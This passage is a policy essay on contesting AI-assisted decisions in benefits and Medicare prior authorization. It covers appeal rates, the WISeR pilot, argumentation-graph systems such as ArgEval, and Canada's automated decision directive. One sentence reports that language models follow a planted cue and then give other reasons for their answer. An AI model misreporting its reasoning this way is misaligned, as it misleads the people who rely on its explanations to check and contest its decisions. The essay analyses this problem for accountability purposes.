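Some evidence also suggests that professionals use language models sensibly at work. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't, so they don't seem to have copied its conclusions. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions another randomized trial, in which accurate chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions. Neither trial establishes that people will notice when a model is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but biased suggestions removed much of the gain, and adding the model's reasoning didn't restore it.

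### Few people appeal

The right to appeal to a person can help only those who use it. Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older and disabled Americans choose in place of traditional Medicare. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's permission before giving a treatment. The insurers report their decisions to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Insurers use a mixture of staff, ordinary software and AI to make these decisions, and the figures don't separate the three, so they don't measure language models specifically.

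According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. That comes to about 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed.

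People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and KFF points out that some appeals may succeed only because the doctor supplies a document missing from the first request, so we can't conclude that four in five of all refusals were wrong. Nobody knows how many of the refusals that weren't appealed would have been reversed, but we can work out what different answers would imply.

| Share of unappealed refusals that an appeal would have reversed | Reversible refusals left standing | Share of all reversible refusals that appeals corrected |
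|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180,000 | 68% |
| 10% | 360,000 | 51% |
| 30% | 1.1 million | 26% |
| 80.7% | 2.9 million | 11.5% |

If more than about one in ten of the unappealed refusals would have been reversed, appeals missed most of the reversible ones. That seems plausible, since four in five of the appealed refusals were reversed. An insurer that cites its many reversals as evidence of a fair appeals process is also admitting that many of its first decisions don't hold up on review.

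Appeals succeed much more often in some settings than in others. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in the private plans that run Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, and 43 percent in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. A government watchdog has suggested that the Medicare Advantage rate may be higher because when an insurer there rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two markets have no such step. If that is the explanation, people review more carefully when they know somebody else will check their work. But the markets differ in many other ways, including the patients and the treatments.

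### A clinician behind every refusal

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which private companies decide prior authorization requests in traditional Medicare. CMS invited the companies to use AI and machine learning, which may or may not include language models. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that a qualified clinician will review every refusal. A doctor can also resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another physician.

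A formal appeal is harder to get. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it becomes available only after the doctor has performed the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay for it. A patient who gives up on an operation after the initial refusal, perhaps for fear of the bill, therefore cannot appeal.

The companies also have a financial incentive to refuse, because they receive a share of the spending they avert. Under CMS payment rules, they earn nothing for a refusal that a resubmission or an appeal overturns, but this deters them only if people contest refusals. KFF reports that in traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programs, people appealed 6.4 percent of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7 percent of those appeals. At those rates, a company would lose its payment on appeal for fewer than 2 refusals in 100. CMS says it will also audit the companies and cut their pay for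 inaccurate decisions, so the deterrent depends heavily on those audits.

Letters that CMS sent in the first three months suggest that human review was not working smoothly. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that one company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the agreed three, and that another had sent no decision letters at all. CMS told a third company that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters and that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Two of the companies replied that the problems came from a rushed start and that they had fixed most of them. Cohen (2026) describes records of delayed and refused care and reports of harm to patients in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, though Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary treatment.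 The letters do show that requiring a clinician's review doesn't ensure that the patient receives a reason she can answer.

### Are human decisions easier to contest?

The case against using a language model is much weaker if the officials it replaces are just as inconsistent and hard to challenge. Both complaints about officials have some basis.

*Refugee Roulette* (2007), by the law professors Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared American immigration judges who decided similar asylum cases. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. The two judges may have heard somewhat different cases, but such differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. An applicant's chances depended heavily on which judge they happened to get. Something similar happens on a smaller scale in benefits offices. In *AI Trust Reshaping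 Administrative Burdens* (2025), people applying for food benefits complained that caseworkers interpreted the same policy differently, and some hoped that language models would be more consistent.

People are also unreliable about their own reasons. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that the position could have mattered. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a plausible reason that wasn't the cause. Language models do something very similar when they follow a planted cue and then give other reasons for their answer.

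Huang and Grote describe critics who conclude from facts like these that demanding explanations for algorithmic decisions sets a double standard. The critics argue that agencies and companies have never had to show what really caused an official's decision, and that requiring this only for machine decisions could push institutions toward human decisions that are no better.

A human reviewer can be questioned, but the law limits this. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary in court about how he had reached a decision, and American courts still rarely allow such questions without strong signs of bad faith. Even when reviewers do answer, they might confabulate their reasons. People can report what they did more reliably than why they did it. The DOGE employees' testimony was damaging partly because they admitted that they hadn't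 read the grant applications, a fact they could report accurately.

People can also be held responsible for their decisions. An official can go to prison for lying under oath about his reasons or lose his job for carelessness, which gives him some reason to be honest and careful. A model can't be jailed or fired. But the agency remains answerable for the model's decisions, at least if other judges follow McMahon in the grants case. Green's point about front-line staff also applies. Blaming a reviewer for a system he didn't choose gives the public someone to punish, but it may not improve later decisions.

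For appeals, the most important reply seems to be that people don't all make the same mistakes. A Colombian applicant whom the strictest Miami judge refused would have had an excellent chance with the most generous one. That is unfair, but it means a new reviewer can reach a different judgment. This variation helps people who appeal without making treatment any more equal for those who don't. A model tends to repeat its mistakes on appeal, although an agency that discovers one can correct it for everyone at once, which it can't do with a hundred reviewers who each have their own habits.

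A human decision therefore isn't always easier to contest than a model's. The woman could ask a human official what he read, and a different official could hear her appeal. With a model, she could ask for it to be rerun with details of her case changed. A decision that a model drafts and a referee signs may be the hardest of the three to contest, because the referee may not know why the draft came out as it did, and rerunning the model won't show what he would have decided without it.

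## How can a system be built so that its decisions can be contested?

An agency could design its system to give the woman whose unemployment claim a model refused something definite to dispute. Landau and colleagues want agencies to consider how people will contest decisions before choosing a technique, because some kinds of AI may make decisions that people can't contest. They also want an "off-ramp", a way to stop using a system if people turn out to be unable to challenge it. They admit that stopping is hard once an agency has spent heavily on a system.

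### The model finds the facts and written rules decide

The most restrictive design limits the model to reading the file and filling in a form, with entries such as the date the job ended and who ended it. Ordinary software then applies written rules to the form. The same form always leads to the same decision, and the software can list every rule the claim failed, so the woman wouldn't fix one problem and then lose because of another she hadn't been told about. She could argue that an entry is false or that a rule misstates the law.

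*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) divides the work similarly. Software handles every check that depends only on structured data, such as which edition of the billing rules applied on a given date and whether two items exclude each other. The model judges only whether the medical notes support an item, and the record keeps its verdict with word-for-word quotations from the notes. With a record like this, the woman could see the employer's phrase "we let her go" next to the entry "resigned" and recognize the mistake without an expert.

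A model can also help to write the rules. In the system that *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes, a model turns legislation into code and cites the paragraph behind each rule, and a separate program applies the code to applicants. A lawyer can then compare each rule with its paragraph. But if the model gives no valid citation, the software looks for a passage with similar meaning, which may not be the one the rule came from. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) similarly turns regulations into checklists and decision trees that a computer can run. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports tests of this approach on food benefits and Medicaid, and describes the field as still at an early stage. People who know the program would therefore have to check every rule, which takes a lot of work at the start but adds little to each claim.

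The model will still make mistakes when it fills in the form. If a decision depends on ten facts and the model gets each right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be right in only 82 percent of files (0.98¹⁰), although many of the mistakes won't affect the outcome. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), about a system at Germany's central bank, warns that a model may answer from what it learned about a company in training instead of from the document. A benefits model might likewise assume that a well-known employer had been laying people off.

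The German system sends ambiguous documents to a person to avoid accepting an ineligible security by mistake. An equally cautious benefits agency would make some eligible people wait, but wouldn't refuse them automatically. It could also send the completed form to the claimant before deciding and ask her to correct it. She knows when she last worked better than the agency does, and she can check a date without understanding the model.

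The main objection is that many legal standards need judgment. Suppose people who quit their jobs for "good cause" are entitled to benefits. The agency can list the causes that count, such as unpaid wages, but then someone who quit to get away from a stalker is denied benefits because nobody thought to list that cause. Or it can add a box marked "good cause: yes or no" for the model to fill in. The rules then look explicit, but the model makes the decision when it fills in the box, and the claimant again can't tell whether another run would have gone her way. It would be better to have an official fill in that box. The design therefore works well for questions about dates, earnings and deadlines, but poorly for deciding whether someone's reasons were good enough.

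### Arguments with weights

Another approach is to have the model supply arguments and let a formula combine them. In argumentative language models, which Freedman and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each one a weight between 0 and 1. Arguments can also support or attack other arguments, and the formula computes the result from the graph they form.

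Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use a formula called DF-QuAD. It first combines the arguments on each side. If their strengths are v₁ to vₙ, the combined strength is

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ).

Let b be the starting weight of the option under consideration, s the combined strength of the arguments for it and a the combined strength of those against. The option's score is

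- b − b(a − s), if a is greater than s;
- b + (1 − b)(s − a), otherwise.

Suppose the option is to pay the woman's claim, b is 0.5, and the agency pays if the final score is above 0.5. Two arguments count against her: the employer's form records a resignation (0.6), and a caseworker doubted her account (0.5). Her request for extra shifts the week before counts in her favor (0.4). The arguments against her combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.3, and the agency refuses the claim.

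She can now work out what would change the result. For example, she could add the text in which her employer told her not to come back, with a weight of 0.8.

| What she changes | Against | For | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Removes the caseworker's doubt | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Adds the text as an argument for paying | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Adds the text as an attack on the resignation argument | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

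She learns that disproving the caseworker's doubt wouldn't be enough, which she wouldn't learn from a refusal letter. But the last two rows are worrying, because she can win or lose with the same evidence at the same weight, depending on where somebody attaches it. When the text attacks the resignation argument, it cuts that argument's strength from 0.6 to 0.12, and she still loses. The case against her also rises from 0.80 to 0.90 if the model writes the caseworker's doubt twice in different words. Someone without a lawyer is unlikely to notice either problem.

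### One graph for everybody

The earlier systems build a new graph for each case, so a correction helps only one person. Dejl and colleagues' system, ArgEval, builds its graphs in advance:

1. A model reads the policy documents and lists the possible decisions.
2. For each decision, it writes arguments for and against, notes when each one applies, and assigns the weights.
3. It turns those conditions into tests that software can run.
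4. When a case arrives, a model extracts the facts. Software removes the arguments that don't apply, along with anything attached to them, and calculates the score.

ArgEval was tested on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, using four sets of clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients. It was compared with a model that scored each treatment directly and with a system that built a new graph for each patient. The table gives the share of scores that matched the correct recommendation, for two small open-weight models.

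| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| New graph for each patient (4 versions) | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
| ArgEval (8 versions) | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

At its best, ArgEval did slightly better than the model alone, and every version generated less than half as much text as the model did. But small design choices made a large difference. The settings that worked best with Qwen reached only 70.1 percent with gpt-oss, so an agency couldn't assume that a good result with one model would carry over to another.

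The test was also fairly lenient, because a score just below 0.5 counted as correct both for treatments a patient shouldn't have and for those a doctor might consider. The correct answers came from a set of rules that an oncologist had reviewed, so software with those rules and the right facts would have scored 100 percent. The experiment therefore can't show how well ArgEval handles questions that rules can't settle, and those questions are the main reason to use it.

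Dejl and colleagues then corrected one patient's recommendations. A weaker version of ArgEval had ranked surgery and an unsuitable course of radiotherapy above a suitable drug. They corrected the radiotherapy ranking by adjusting the weights of the arguments about it. Surgery ranked too high because the model hadn't inferred that the tumor's location ruled it out, so they clarified the descriptions of two facts the model had to extract. Accuracy over all 360 patients rose from 80.1 to 87.8 percent, level with the model alone. This is a large gain from correcting one case, but they knew the right answer, and the other patients were combinations of the same few characteristics.

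Correcting the woman's own graph would change only her case, but lowering the weight of resignation forms in the shared graph would change every later claim with such a form, including claims from people who really did resign. That is closer to making a rule than to deciding an appeal, so the agency should first try the change on past files and hear from people other than her. A shared graph also makes it easy to find others with the same complaint. If the agency has kept the extracted facts, it can list every past refusal in which the faulty argument counted and recalculate the scores without running the model again. It could not do this search if the model just wrote a letter.

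### Is the graph the real reason?

Dejl and colleagues describe the graph as an "inherently faithful" explanation. This is true of the final calculation, which anyone can check with a calculator. But the graph doesn't show why the caseworker's doubt has a weight of 0.5 rather than 0.2. A model assigned that weight, and it is as hard to find out why as it would be if the model had issued a refusal directly.

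This is a bigger problem when the model builds a new graph for each person, because it processes the person's file before setting the weights. Their religion or way of writing could then shift the weights without appearing anywhere in the graph. ArgEval sets its weights before it processes any claimant's file, so such details can affect only how it extracts facts. A shared weight may still be unfair, but people can see it and object to it. This seems a better reason to use ArgEval than its accuracy.

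Officials could also set the weights themselves. The graph would then represent the agency's policy, without a model's hidden preferences. But any particular number would be hard to defend, because the law doesn't assign numerical weights to evidence. Under DF-QuAD, three doubts that weigh 0.5 each combine to 0.875 and outweigh a document that weighs 0.8, even if the document ought to settle the matter. This is probably the strongest objection to using these graphs for legal entitlements. They are better suited to decisions in which several considerations compete, such as which of many worthwhile projects to fund. The main drawback is the time experts would spend reviewing arguments and weights. Dejl and colleagues leave user studies for later, so it is also not yet known whether ordinary people can dispute a graph.

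### The model decides, with safeguards around it

An agency that still wants the model to judge the whole file could tell the woman beforehand that it uses a model, and give her the file as the model received it along with the decision. It could also fix the number of runs in advance, say at 11, so that nobody can keep running the file until one run ends in refusal. The letter would report how the runs split, and a person would decide any claim on which they disagreed. At her denial rate of 0.7, all 11 runs would end in refusal only about 2 percent of the time, so a person would almost certainly decide her claim. Someone with a denial rate of 0.98 would get 11 refusals 80 percent of the time. Repeated runs therefore help identify close cases, but people whom the model consistently misjudges still need an appeal.

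The reviewer on appeal should decide before seeing the model's draft or its result. Hiding the result is difficult because a reviewer who handles only appeals knows that every file ended in refusal. The agency would have to mix in files that nobody appealed, including some grants. That takes staff time, but it would also show the agency how many of its unappealed refusals were wrong, which Medicare's appeal figures can't show.

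Canada has made some of these safeguards official policy for federal departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces" an official's judgment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes cases where an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the directive by having an officer sign off on the system's output, as it might avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. The directive sorts systems into four levels by likely impact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a person must make the final decision at the top two levels.

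The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that, above the lowest impact level, someone refused a benefit be told the main factors behind the system's output and how officers had used it. Departments would also have to record complaints and every time a person overrode the system, and use those records to find faults. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and *SCITUS* (2026) gives June 24, 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

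The directive's 2023 text requires a department that uses proprietary software to obtain and keep every released version of it. Companies that rent out leading language models rarely hand over the parameters, so a strict reading would rule those models out. A department might reply that a rented service isn't a software component. The text also lets the government test the system and bring in outside auditors, but it gives applicants no such right. Departments must tell people about existing appeals, but the directive doesn't create any new ones. It doesn't cover private companies, although *SCITUS* reports that a bill introduced in June 2026 would make them explain significant automated decisions.

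The directive was in force when Canada's immigration department attributed an electrician's duties to Kémy Adé, so a good policy isn't enough by itself. Landau and colleagues recommend testing a system with real examples before it goes live, to see whether people can actually challenge its decisions. An agency could, for instance, give volunteers mistaken refusals and count how many they get reversed. Landau and colleagues also recommend writing the ability to contest decisions into contracts, so that a vendor can't use trade secrecy to block a challenge. They would treat a high rate of challenges as a warning. A low rate is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that people have given up.

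The extra runs cost little, and most of the expense is in the reviewers. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that challenges can save money in the long run by uncovering systemic errors. That may be so, but the agency's immediate savings depend on most people not appealing, which gives it little reason to make appealing easier. If an appeal takes an hour to review and 10,000 people a year are refused, reviewers need 1,150 hours at Medicare Advantage's appeal rate of 11.5%, and 10,000 hours if everyone appeals.

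The more basic objection is that even with all these safeguards, the woman doesn't learn why the model refused her. She could have the full prompt and know that eight of 11 runs went against her, and still have to guess the reason. The design is therefore most defensible where a decision needs judgment, the agency can reverse it quickly, and nobody loses rent money in the meantime.

### Should agencies use generated reasons at all?

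Pasquale and Malgieri would keep model-written reasons out of official decisions altogether, even if models stopped inventing facts and showing bias, because a model would still write the reasons to fit the outcome. They also point out that writing reasons is a check on the decision. A judge with a hazy memory of a statute may have to reread it to write the opinion, and may then change the result. If a model drafts a fluent defense of the judge's first impression, the judge loses that opportunity to reconsider.

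Describing language models as mere next-word predictors is too dismissive, given later evidence that a model's explanations help people predict its decisions. But the argument about writing doesn't depend on that description. An official who has to explain a refusal himself may go back to the employer's letter for a quotation and find that it doesn't mention a resignation.

But a backlog also denies people a remedy. Pasquale and Malgieri themselves provide some of the best evidence for this. In one year's group of about 1.04 million applicants for US disability benefits, 36 percent succeeded at first and 59 percent in the end. More than 200,000 people therefore probably waited for money they were entitled to, some of them for years. They also cite an estimate that thousands of people have died while waiting. Even a perfectly reasoned decision is little use to someone who has lost their home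 by the time it arrives. AI may help with more than speed. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports from a randomized trial that it may reduce the differences between officials.

Faster decisions alone don't give people a remedy. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, reports that understaffed state agencies are trying out AI in benefits administration, and that one agency claims its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If nobody wrote those rules down, people can't dispute them, and anyone the system wrongly refused ends up waiting in another queue.

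Pasquale and Malgieri propose reducing delay by letting software grant claims but never refuse a plausible one. The software would approve applications that closely resemble the strongest past claims, without giving individual reasons and subject to regular audits. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a week and its staff can decide 800, so the backlog grows by 200. If software approves 250 obvious claims, the staff have 750 left to decide and the backlog shrinks by 50 a week.

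This would cause some mistaken payments, and the agency might later demand the money back from people who have spent it. Officials will also know that the software didn't approve the files they receive, and may start to count that against the claims. The agency could reduce this second risk by also sending them some of the obvious claims, without marking which ones they are.

Officials would still have to write the refusals under the proposal. If the office refuses 400 claims a week and each letter takes 15 minutes, the letters would take 100 hours a week, or two to three full-time jobs.
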